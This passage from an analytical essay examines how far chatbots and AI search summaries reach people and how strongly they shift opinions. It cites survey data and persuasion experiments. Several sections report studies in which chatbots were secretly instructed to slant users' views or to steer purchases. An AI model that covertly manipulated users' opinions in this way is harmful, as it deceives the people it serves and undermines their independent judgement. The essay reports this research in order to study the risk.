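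The change in average opinion had no significant correlation with the share of people in each group, but this does not show that non-users make no difference. The simulations gave the AI positive and negative opinions equally often, so shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. The correlation would have been close to zero even if non-users had greatly reduced the size of each shift.

In one experiment that comes closer to testing variety, Li and colleagues fixed the AI's opinion at −1 and occasionally added pairs of people who never changed their minds. Average opinion ended up less negative whether the newcomers held the opposite opinion, a neutral one or random ones. This suggests that people who don't follow the AI can weaken its influence without being organised against it. But all the simulations had a single AI, so they cannot show what happens when people have several to choose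 from.

### Several voices in one chatbot

Ghosh and colleagues propose building variety into the chatbot, with an interface that shows several personas at once, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher, and leaves the user to weigh their answers. They argue that a single polished answer hides disagreement and gives users little reason to look for what is missing. Their paper reviews earlier work and does not test the design on users.

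In the usual version, one model writes for all the personas, which is an obvious weakness. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement without human users. They gave 25 AI agents different occupations and starting opinions but ran them all on the same small model. The agents discussed a contested topic, such as abortion or immigration, for ten rounds.

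For comparison, the researchers also ran the same agents alone, showing each one only its own earlier replies. The agents' opinions still lost an average of 44 percent of their variance, most of it by the second reply. Agents that read one another's replies ended up with less variety than this in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still held an opinion was on the same side. Changing the instructions mostly delayed the loss of variety by about a round.

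Keeping the personas from reading each other's answers would therefore help, but would not make them independent. Hearing the same slant from four personas may even be worse than hearing it from one. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and colleagues in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, and warn that an interface with a biased set of personas could be a more sophisticated form of manipulation.

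A design by Feng and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues also describe, arguably offers more real variety because it combines a general model with smaller ones trained on the writing of different political or cultural communities. However, whoever runs the system still decides which communities to include and how to combine the models' answers.

### The reply from the non-use side

Defenders of non-use can use the effective-number formula to support their own case. If AI companies train their systems on much the same text, adding a sixth chatbot to the five in the earlier example raises the effective number only from 1.47 to 1.50. Adding instead a source whose errors are unrelated to the chatbots' errors raises it to 2.0, even if that source gets only the same weight as each chatbot. It could be a reporter at the scene, a local doctor or an old reference book.

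Kohli's results offer some support. Panels of ten people had an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8, about twice that of the nine models. But the comparison probably makes people look more independent than they are. Kohli drew the panels from pooled answers as if the annotators were interchangeable, which hides any errors that particular people tend to share, and the answer counted as correct was the one most people gave. The annotators also didn't share friends, newspapers and churches the way people in one village might.

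The reply is a good argument for keeping sources outside AI, but a weaker one for having many non-users, since chatbot users can read a newspaper too. Non-use matters more among the people who produce the newspaper. If its reporters check their facts with the same chatbots, the newspaper's errors will start to resemble the chatbots' errors. Once its errors correlate at 0.6 with those of each chatbot, the newspaper adds no more than a sixth chatbot would, and the effective number falls back to 1.5.

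## How many people are outside, and whether they will stay there

Most people who don't use the big AI systems have an internet connection. The ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet and 2 billion do not. In autumn 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet reported more than 1 billion monthly users of Google's Gemini app. Even if nobody used both, about 4.1 billion people online would use neither, roughly twice the number offline. Some of those 4.1 billion use other AI systems, especially in China, where neither company offers its chatbot. The company totals are rough, since a person with two accounts may count twice.

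Offline people live mostly in poorer and more rural places. In high-income countries, 93 percent of people use the internet, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. The share is 82 percent in cities and 63 percent in the countryside. Low-income countries account for less than 1 percent of ChatGPT's web traffic, according to a study by Liu and Wang that Ford and Ford cite.

In richer countries, roughly half the population doesn't use chatbots. In the US, the figure was 51 percent of adults in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Gottfried and colleagues report that 34 percent of adults under 30 don't use chatbots, compared with 58 percent of those aged 50 to 64 and 77 percent of those aged 65 and over. Among lower-income adults, 59 percent don't use them, compared with 34 percent of upper-income adults.

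Lee (2026) compares these figures with Korean ones in *AI 챗봇 안 쓰는 미국 성인 51%, 거절인가 밀려남인가*, a Korean essay on whether non-users refuse AI or get left behind. In a 2025 South Korean government survey of 50,750 people, 55.5 percent had not used generative AI. The survey included children as young as three, so the share among adults may differ. Lee also notes that Pew's October 2026 analysis of non-users reused the February interviews, so it is not a newer count.

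### Why American surveys disagree

A poll by Elon University found far fewer non-users. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 65 percent of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. The Census Bureau survey that Ford and Ford analysed gives a number between the two.

| Survey | What it counted | Users | Everyone else |
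|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Adults who ever use a chatbot | 49% | 51% |
| Ford and Ford, Census Bureau data | Adults in a household where someone used AI in the past two months | 57% | 43% |
| Rainie and Anderson, May 2026 | Adults who used a language model in the past week | 65% | 35% |

The Census figure is easy to reconcile with Pew's, because a whole household counts as users if one teenager uses a chatbot, and the question also covered AI inside other products. The Elon figure is harder to reconcile. It covers only people who used a chatbot in the last week, so it should be lower than Pew's figure for all chatbot users, but it is higher. In Pew's survey, 34 percent of adults used a chatbot several times a week or more, and another 15 percent used one "less often", which could include once a week. The comparable Pew figure is therefore between 34 and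 49 percent, against Elon's 65 percent.

The three months between the polls explain little of the difference between their results. Pew's figure rose from 33 percent in August 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026, or just under 1 point a month, so three months of growth would account for about 3 points. Sampling error would add a few more at most, since the margin of error is 1.6 points for Pew's poll and about 3 for a poll of 1,505 people, like Elon's.

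The figures for individual chatbots are a better clue. Elon found that 43 percent of adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, and Pew found that 44 percent ever use it. The two polls are also within 3 points of each other for Copilot, Meta AI, Claude and Grok. But for Gemini, Elon found 38 percent and Pew found 24. Google puts Gemini's name on features of its phones, email and search engine, so some people may report using Gemini when they have only read what Google showed them. Neither poll tested this, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because Elon's figure for weekly ChatGPT use is surprisingly high too, nearly as high as Pew's figure for any use at all.

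The form of the question probably matters too. Pew asked, "Do you ever use an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot?" Someone who tried one last Tuesday might answer no because they don't think of themselves as someone who uses chatbots, but still say yes if asked about the past week. Pew's results on news show how large such effects can be. In February, 13 percent of adults said yes when asked whether they use chatbots to get news. In August, Pew offered a scale from "often" to "never", and 35 percent chose something other than "never" (Haner 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Growth can't explain most of that difference, since the scale had already given about 25 percent in 2025. Over half of the 35 percent chose "rarely", an answer the February question did not offer.

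Finally, the samples may differ in how well they cover people who rarely go online. A poll that reached fewer of these people and did not correct for it would overestimate how many people use AI. Pew recruits its panel by post, interviewed 189 of the 5,119 respondents by telephone, and weights the answers by how often people use the internet.

Pew's figure is probably the better guide to the effect of a slant that works by repetition, because a person who opened a chatbot once last week has not had much exposure. Elon's may be the better guide for a single false claim on a busy day. In the earlier example of a 2-point effect without spillover, Elon's figure would raise the average shift from 0.98 points to 1.3.

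### AI summaries in search results

Six in ten US adults read AI search summaries, and the age breakdown in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* shows that they include many older people who don't use chatbots. The last column of the table below gives the largest share of people who could be neither using chatbots nor reading the summaries. It assumes that everyone who uses a chatbot also reads the summaries. If some don't, the share is smaller.

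| Age | Use chatbots | Read AI search summaries | Do neither, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 72% | 28% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 68% | 32% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 59% | 41% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 38% | 62% |
| All adults | 49% | 60% | 40% |

If people who read AI search summaries count as reached by AI, the share of adults outside its reach falls from 51 percent to 40 percent or less. Among people aged 50 to 64, it falls from 58 percent to 41 percent or less. Those still counted as outside include people who weren't sure whether they had read a summary. Among people aged 65 and over, 14 percent weren't sure.

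Even fewer people never see an AI search summary. In August 2026, Pew asked people how often they come across these summaries, whether or not they read them. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77 percent said they see them at least sometimes and 4 percent said never. Another 4 percent did not use search engines, and the rest saw the summaries rarely or weren't sure.

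A person may also read only the summary. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) reports that, in data from March 2025, users who saw an AI summary were less likely to click through to other websites than those who did not. The summary may not be the cause, since Google may show summaries more often for simple questions that people would not have pursued anyway. Either way, those readers had fewer chances to notice that a summary was wrong.

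Search engines and chatbots are also becoming harder to tell apart. In July 2026, Google's chief executive described Search as "one seamless search experience across AI Overviews and AI Mode" (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). AI Overviews summarize search results, and AI Mode lets people ask follow-up questions as they would with a chatbot. OpenAI says use of search inside ChatGPT nearly tripled in a year. Somebody who has refused every chatbot but still looks things up on Google is, for most practical purposes, a user of Google's AI.

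It is just as common for people who use chatbots never to consult them on a particular subject. Haner found that 65 percent of adults never get news from chatbots and only 1 percent prefer to. These figures, along with the 8 percent who had consulted chatbots about the 2026 elections, suggest that a political slant might reach more Americans through search summaries than through conversation. But it would reach them a few lines at a time, without the back-and-forth that lets a chatbot answer objections.

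### AI without an internet connection

People can encounter AI without an internet connection. In December 2024 OpenAI opened a US phone number, 1-800-CHATGPT, that let callers talk to ChatGPT for 15 minutes a month from any phone, including a landline, without an account.

In poor countries, telephones could extend the reach of AI much further. The ITU reports that 57 percent of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, but only 32 percent of the population use the internet. The two figures cover slightly different age groups, but they suggest that roughly a quarter of people there have a phone and are not online. A voice service that works on an ordinary call could reach them if it worked in their language and somebody paid for the call.

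Political campaigns already use synthetic voices in mass phone calls. By one industry estimate, Indian voters received more than 50 million calls with AI-cloned voices in the two months before voting began in the 2024 general election. In January of that year, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Such calls would not pass on a chatbot's slant, because a campaigner supplies the message, but they can reach voters who are offline.

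Radio can reach people who have no phone. For about six months until April 2025, the Sydney station CADA broadcast a weekday music show without telling listeners that its presenter, "Thy", was an AI voice. Ratings put the audience at about 72,000. The same arrangement would work anywhere with a transmitter, including offline villages. A human presenter who asks a chatbot to write the morning bulletin has much the same effect, and the audience is even less likely to notice.

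None of these cases shows that AI has changed what offline people believe. But they do show that AI output reaches some of the 2 billion people without internet, so the number it never reaches is below 2 billion, by an amount nobody has counted.

### What keeps people outside

Whether non-users stay that way depends partly on why they don't use chatbots. Pew asked them how much each of five reasons mattered. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60 percent, concern about personal information for 54 percent, distrust of the answers for 45 percent, not knowing how to use a chatbot for 29 percent, and fear of other people's judgement for 3 percent.

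The list of reasons had no entry for cost, an employer's ban, an interface that a disabled person can't use or the lack of an internet connection, so people with those reasons had to pick something else or nothing. Non-use may therefore be less voluntary than these results suggest. Lack of interest, as Lee observes, covers both people who have considered chatbots and declined and people who have never thought about them. The second group must be large, since 13 percent of adults in the same survey had heard nothing at all about chatbots. If none of them use one, they make up about a quarter of all non-users and nearly four in ten non-users aged 65 and over.

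In South Korea, surveys differ on why people don't use generative AI. In the government survey, 49.5 percent of non-users had no interest or saw no need, and among teenage non-users the figure was 68.2 percent. About a quarter of non-users over 60 said they didn't know how to use it. In a separate survey of 4,324 people who go online by smartphone every day, 63.5 percent of non-users said generative AI was hard to use or learn, and 59.2 percent said it cost too much. All of these people already had a phone and a data plan, and free chatbots exist, so many of those who cited cost may have overestimated the price. Lee cautions that press reports of the survey do not explain how the question was worded.

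Cost is a more convincing explanation than lack of coverage for why some people are entirely offline. About 97 percent of the world's population lives within range of at least a 3G mobile network, and 76 percent uses the internet. So at least 21 percent of people are within range but offline, compared with at most 3 percent who are out of range. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1 percent of average income, three times the level the ITU treats as affordable. Skills, electricity and the price of a phone presumably matter too.

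Another group doesn't use AI because rules prevent it, as with the Danish workers whose employers restrict ChatGPT. Such rules can end overnight, and the people they kept out may then start using AI at the same time.

Some of these reasons will probably last longer than others. Convictions about privacy can last for decades, and each new scandal would strengthen them. Habit protects people less, because it only stops them from seeking AI out. Someone who has used the same search engine for twenty years now gets AI summaries without changing anything they do.

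### Communities and governments that keep other options open

Communities can make non-use last by deciding on it together. The Old Order Amish, Christian farming communities in North America with about 400,000 adults and children, decide together whether to use each technology. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, has its own rules, which the members reaffirm before communion twice a year. Early in the twentieth century, districts in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from the home, partly because they expected calls to replace visits. Many later allowed a shared telephone in a shed at the end of a lane. Members may not own cars, but they may ride in one that somebody else drives.

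Someone who gives up the telephone alone misses invitations, but when an Amish district decides together to do without it, neighbours still visit and write letters. The community keeps its own alternatives in use, while Wyatt had to rely on London's buses for hers.

Amish rules mainly restrict what members own and what enters the home, and they leave plenty of contact with outsiders. An Amish farmer can ask a driver or a feed merchant to look something up, and the answer may come from a chatbot. The Amish are also only about 0.1 percent of the US population, so their abstention has no visible effect on national averages. They are more useful as evidence that a community can refuse a technology for a century without collapsing or cutting itself off.

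Governments can keep alternatives to online services available for far more people. In January 2024 the parliament of the Brussels region passed an ordinance that moves administrative procedures online but requires public bodies to remain reachable in person, by telephone and by post. South Korea's Digital Inclusion Act, which its National Assembly passed in December 2024, is weaker. It requires the government to try to provide other ways of getting services, but Lee notes that this does not guarantee they will be provided.

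As a civil defence measure, the Swedish government sent every household the booklet *In Case of Crisis or War* in late 2024. It advises people to keep cash and a battery-powered or hand-cranked radio at home. Most people who follow this advice use the internet heavily. Like the older staff at Beth Israel hospital, they would have something to fall back on without giving up digital technology.

All three measures deal with exclusion or breakdown. They were not designed with biased AI in mind and would help against it only in part. A counter in a Brussels town hall lets residents ask a person. But as with the newspaper whose reporters rely on chatbots, the counter is an independent source only if the clerk can answer without a chatbot, which none of the measures requires.

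### How fast the outside is shrinking

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to figures announced on stage and recorded in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI put the number above 900 million in early 2026 and, counting all its products, at 1.2 billion in September. CTV News reports that the company had expected to pass 1 billion earlier in the year but met stronger competition. One competitor was Google's Gemini, which had over 650 million monthly users in autumn 2025, according to Google, and passed 1 billion a year later.

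In the United States, the share of adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18 percent in July 2023 to 44 percent in February 2026. The share who use any chatbot rose from 33 to 49 percent in 18 months, or nearly 11 points a year. The true increase may be larger, because Pew used to ask whether people had ever used a chatbot and now asks the stricter question of whether they use one. If the measured rate held for another year, non-users would fall from 51 percent of adults to about 40 percent.

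Non-users' own expectations are roughly consistent with this. Five percent of them thought it very or extremely likely that they would use a chatbot within 12 months, and 16 percent thought it somewhat likely. If all of these people started and no current user stopped, the share of adults who are non-users would fall to 40 percent. If only the first group started, it would be about 48 percent. The 67 percent of non-users who thought it unlikely make up a third of all adults, and those who said "not at all likely" make up a fifth.

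People often misjudge what they will do with a new technology, so a fifth is not a dependable minimum. But other signs suggest that growth may slow well before everyone uses AI. Use of ChatGPT has stopped rising among Americans under 30, a third of whom don't use any chatbot. *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*, from the market-research firm EMARKETER, forecasts that generative AI will reach just over half of US internet users by 2027 and almost 60 percent by 2030. That forecast may already be out of date, since Elon's poll puts weekly use above it.

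Korean data also point to a persistent group of non-users. Among people who go online with a smartphone every day, the share who had tried generative AI rose from 24.0 to 38.9 percent in a year. Yet in a panel that followed 8,002 people through 2024 and 2025, 72.9 percent used no generative AI in either year. Nearly four fifths of these people knew little or nothing about AI, and that proportion hardly changed.

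The offline population is shrinking more slowly. The ITU estimates it at 26 percent of the world (2.1 billion people) in 2025 and 24 percent (2 billion) in 2026. Its original estimate for 2025 was 2.2 billion, and because that revision is as large as the year's decline, the exact pace is uncertain. At 2 percentage points a year, connecting everyone would take 12 years. It will probably take longer, because the people still offline are increasingly those who are hardest and least profitable to connect.

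Exposure to AI through search is growing faster than chatbot use, and it doesn't require people to sign up for anything. The share of US adults who see AI summaries often or extremely often rose from 45 to 59 percent between 2025 and 2026. Eddy notes that part of this rise may come from people getting better at noticing the summaries.

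## How strongly a channel moves the people it reaches

For chatbots, estimates of the direct effect, d, differ by a factor of ten within a single experiment.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues ran that experiment in the summer of 2026. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, like commercial ones, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by e-mail. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. For four weeks these volunteers used an ordinary version for paid tasks such as planning a trip, which gave them time to get used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of the active volunteers to three groups.

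For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people had an unmodified chatbot. The remaining 632 also had the unmodified chatbot, but finished with one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income. The other two groups finished with a chat about autumn.

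The covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), compared with 0.36 standard deviations (0.49 points) for the single open conversation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the covert effect runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, about twice the estimate. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no upward trend.

### Why so little got through

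Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the argument, mostly because they talked to the chatbot about other things. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5 percent. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of its conversations with the covert group, and some of those mentions were too hedged to count as arguing its side. Only about half of the people who completed the final survey had a conversation in which it argued its side. The other half used the chatbot every week but were in effect unexposed on this subject.

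Dividing the average effect by the share of people who received the argument gives an estimated effect on those people of about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034/0.51). That is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Failure to reach people therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the argument's weaker effect on the people it reached accounts for a factor of about five.

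Passing remarks give a chatbot little room to persuade. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repeating the persuasion did not clearly make it more effective. The researchers ranked users by how many chances their earlier conversations would have given the chatbot to raise the subject. The top third then averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

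Timing may explain some of the rest. People in the open group answered the survey straight after their conversation, while people who received a covert remark might have seen it weeks earlier. Among users whose conversations had offered an opening for such a remark in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. This comparison is less reliable, because users' own behaviour determined who was in that group.

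Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to go on using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial disadvantage that would discourage a company from trying covert persuasion. The disadvantage was small, though. The covert group trusted the platform about as much as the others did, and the number of messages they sent did not differ significantly.

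### When politics is the subject

Survey experiments avoid the problem of exposure by paying people to discuss a chosen issue. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. On average, conversations lasted nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. With the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training, the estimated shift was 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

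GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but those claims were then less likely to be true. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue from information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

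More recent models persuade people better than campaign advertising does. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. The chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. A campaign video of up to a minute raised it by 13.5 points. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, though Grok still beat the video.

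These results concern what people say they think, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what 14,779 British adults did after talking with an AI for about seven minutes. In one experiment, people whom the AI tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition than people who had chatted with it about something neutral. In a second experiment, which used other persuasive strategies, the difference was 19.7 points.

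The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures, and the researchers found no significant correlation between the two effects. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A channel could therefore get more people to act while hardly changing average opinion, and a formula for the average shift in opinion would not include this effect. The result may not extend to marches or strikes, which take more effort than signing a petition.

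### The price of an audience

To persuade people through chatbot conversations, a campaign first has to find people willing to have them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to recruit people with advertisements on Meta's social networks. The first advertisement offered no payment, cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations. The second offered a dollar for a chat. It appeared to 8,253 people and led to 73 conversations with at least two messages from the user, fewer than one for every hundred people who saw it.

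One team of researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison relies on more generous assumptions for the chatbot than for the videos. The researchers assumed that chatbot conversations would work as well in a real campaign as in their survey experiment, where about 5 percentage points of extra support remained a month later. They assumed that videos would have 1 percent of their survey effect, the lowest figure suggested by the 12 experts they consulted. With the median expert's figure of 14 percent, a vote gained through video advertisements would cost about $7, making the chatbot several times more expensive.

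The experiment shows more convincingly that its approach would be hard to expand. Even if the paid advertisement reached 130 million American adults and kept its response rate, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes by the researchers' own generous estimate.

This obstacle applies to campaigns that have no users of their own. The owner of a popular chatbot already has an audience, and running a conversation costs about five cents. The owner's difficulty is that most users want to talk about something else, a problem Velez and colleagues also encountered.

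### Questions that users ask themselves

That difficulty disappears when a user asks a chatbot how to vote. Neither the covert experiment nor the survey experiments test this case directly, but a pilot that Velez and colleagues ran before the main study comes close. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had hidden instructions to present social media as good for mental health, and for the rest it gave a balanced account.

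| What the chatbot did | Shift in opinion, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Slipped in remarks on basic income over eight weeks | 0.03 |
| Slanted its answers covertly when people discussed social media | 0.17 |
| Argued openly about basic income in one conversation | 0.36 |

The topics differ, so the table gives only a rough ordering. It suggests that a hidden slant has an effect several times stronger when it concerns the subject of the conversation than when the chatbot has to introduce that subject. Results on commercial advice, which people often seek, are consistent with this. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), five models that tried to steer people subtly succeeded between 29 and 51 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

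People seldom ask chatbots about elections, even during a campaign. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Americans' conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. On the researchers' own platform, the 3,160 participants had 1,501 conversations about the midterm elections in eight weeks, so more than half had none. The people who raise politics tend to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are usually the hardest to change.

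### Better models and longer use

A more capable model is likely to argue better. Across the models that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested, ten times as much computing power in training was associated with 1.6 more points of persuasion. Later training produced a 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, so a company could gain more from training a model to persuade than from making it bigger. Reward modelling, in which a second model picks the reply most likely to persuade, raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, so highly persuasive models are not limited to the largest companies.

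In the covert experiment, people's lack of interest in talking about economics was a bigger constraint than the models' persuasive skill. In a separate test, the platform's two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, moved opinion by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations when they argued about basic income. A better model might find more openings and use them more gracefully, but it could not make people want to discuss economics.

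The effects of years of use are harder to judge. Velez and colleagues ran their treatment for eight weeks and cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the effect was so small. In the social media pilot, the effect had fallen from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks and was indistinguishable from zero after about nine. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

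This fading limits how much repeated conversations can shift a person's opinion. Suppose that 40 percent of an effect survives each month and that a person has an equally persuasive conversation every month. The total effect then approaches 1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. For an average conversation in that study, the limit would be about 16 points. But this calculation leaves out any effect that years of use might have on trust. It also leaves out the possibility that people choose new friends and newspapers to match their new opinions, which could make the change permanent.

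### The arrival of Fox News

The conservative television channel Fox News began broadcasting in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies had added it in about a fifth of the towns they served. Neighbouring towns often got it in different years, depending on when their cable company agreed to carry it. *The Fox News Effect* compared 9,256 towns and found that the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel than in those that didn't. The two groups had shown no such difference before Fox News existed.

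A small change in a town can come from a large change in a few viewers. To separate the two, DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate a *persuasion rate*, the share of people not already convinced whom a message convinces when it reaches them. In its simplest form, the rate is

(y₁ − y₀) / [e × (1 − y₀)].

The persuasion rate of a message is (y₁ − y₀)/(e(1 − y₀)), where y₁ is the share of people who do what the message asks where it is available, y₀ is the share who do so where it is not, and e is the share it reaches where it is available. In New Haven in 1998, turnout was 42.2 percent among people whom canvassers left alone and 46.3 percent among those they tried to visit, of whom they reached 27 percent. The persuasion rate was 0.041/(0.27 × 0.578), so canvassing persuaded about 26 percent of the people it reached who would not otherwise have voted.

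Fox News needs an adjustment, because winning over a Democrat adds a Republican vote and removes a Democratic one, while bringing out a non-voter only adds one. Write t for turnout and D for the share of adults who vote Democratic. The persuasion rate becomes

(rise in Republican vote share / rise in audience) × t²/D.

In 2000, t was 0.56 and D was 0.306, so the last factor is about 1.02 and the result depends mostly on who counts as a viewer.

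| | Comparing towns in the same congressional district | Comparing towns in the same county |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in Republican vote share | 0.42 points | 0.69 points |
| Extra people who watched at all in a week | 12.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Persuasion rate for these viewers | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| Extra people who watched for a full half-hour | 3.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Persuasion rate for these viewers | 11.6% | 28.3% |

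For a given number of changed votes, the estimated persuasion rate falls as more people are counted as viewers. Estimates for AI will have the same problem, since it is unclear whether someone who glances at a search summary once a week counts as exposed. The calculation also attributes all the changed votes in a town to viewers, including any that changed because viewers talked to their neighbours.

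Turnout also rose, especially in Democratic districts, which suggests that some of the new Republican votes came not from Democrats but from conservatives who would have stayed at home without the channel. *The Political Impact of Media Bias* therefore distinguishes the persuasion rate from a *mobilisation rate*, the share of non-voters who vote because of the channel. The petition experiments found a similar difference between changing people's minds and prompting them to act.

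Velez and colleagues' results can be put on the same scale. Their open conversation moved 21 percent of people to the chatbot's side on a yes-or-no question. Everyone in that group was exposed, so the persuasion rate was at least 21 percent. The covert version moved 1 percent with about half exposed, so its rate was at least 2 percent, although the margin of error includes zero. Fox News falls between the two on most measures. It affected actual votes, and the effect had not shrunk by 2004, so a slanted channel that people keep choosing can apparently keep its effect for years.

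DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News shifted about 200,000 votes nationally in 2000, probably enough to decide the presidential election. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. This fits the argument that each source has less influence when people can choose among several, at least if the sources differ.

### From minimal effects to unequal ones

Many researchers would have found even these effects surprisingly large. After the Ohio study of 1940 found few converts, other researchers came to think the media had little influence. In 1960 Joseph Klapper explained this with his theory of selective exposure, which holds that people choose media that suit their existing views and notice the parts that agree with them. The idea that persuasion has little effect was still current in 2018, when Joshua Kalla and David Broockman put the words "minimal persuasive effects"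 in the title of their review of 49 field experiments on campaign contact.

Other media effects are also small on average. *Five Challenges for the Future of Media-Effects Research* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2013) describes typical effects as small to moderate at best. For violent video games and aggression, combined studies give correlations of 0.08 to 0.19, so playing the games accounts for 1 to 4 percent of the differences in aggression among players.

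Some people may change far more than average. *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model* (Valkenburg and Peter, 2013) attributes such differences to three kinds of susceptibility. *Dispositional susceptibility* comes from personality, values, beliefs and moods. *Developmental susceptibility* depends on a person's stage of life and is strongest in childhood and early adulthood. *Social susceptibility* comes from family, friends, school, work and the norms of a society. A lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot might be susceptible in all three ways, while a retired civil servant who argues about politics every week with a large family might not be susceptible in any of them.

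They add that the effects of media can in turn influence how people use it. For example, violent media may make a teenager more aggressive, which may lead the teenager to seek out more of it. If the same happens with chatbots, people persuaded by a slanted chatbot could come to use it more, and the effect would build up in the group where it started.

According to CcaM, a research centre in Amsterdam, Jessica Piotrowski and Patti Valkenburg call most children "dandelions" because they cope with almost anything they see. They call a minority "orchids" because these children suffer more than most from harmful media and benefit more from good media.

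The same chatbot can also move people in opposite directions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with a chatbot that either was neutral or framed the facts to favour higher or lower spending. People tended to move towards a chatbot that appealed to their values. But a third of conservatives became more committed to their original positions after talking to the chatbot that favoured cuts, as did more than half of liberals after talking to the one that favoured increases. The study was exploratory, and a third of the people recruited dropped out or did not qualify, so the exact shares are unreliable.

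There is little evidence that political persuasion works mainly on a susceptible few. Velez and colleagues found larger effects among the heaviest users of their platform, but most differences between groups were within the margin of error. They also cite an analysis of 59 experiments on political advertisements by Alexander Coppock and colleagues, which found small effects regardless of who received the message. People may differ more in how they respond to years of confiding in a chatbot than to a single advertisement, but nobody has shown that they do.

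### A few people who see almost everything

Exposure is much more clearly unequal. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from 1,496 American users with the posts in their Twitter feeds. They estimate that these accounts could have reached 32 million people in the US.

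The most exposed 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposures, and the top 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. The average person in the top 1 percent had about 3,000 times as many of these posts in their feed as the average person in the bottom 90 percent. In each of the last weeks of the campaign, the median user had none. The top 1 percent of this sample is only about 15 people, so the 70 percent figure is a rough estimate, but exposure was clearly concentrated in a small share of users.

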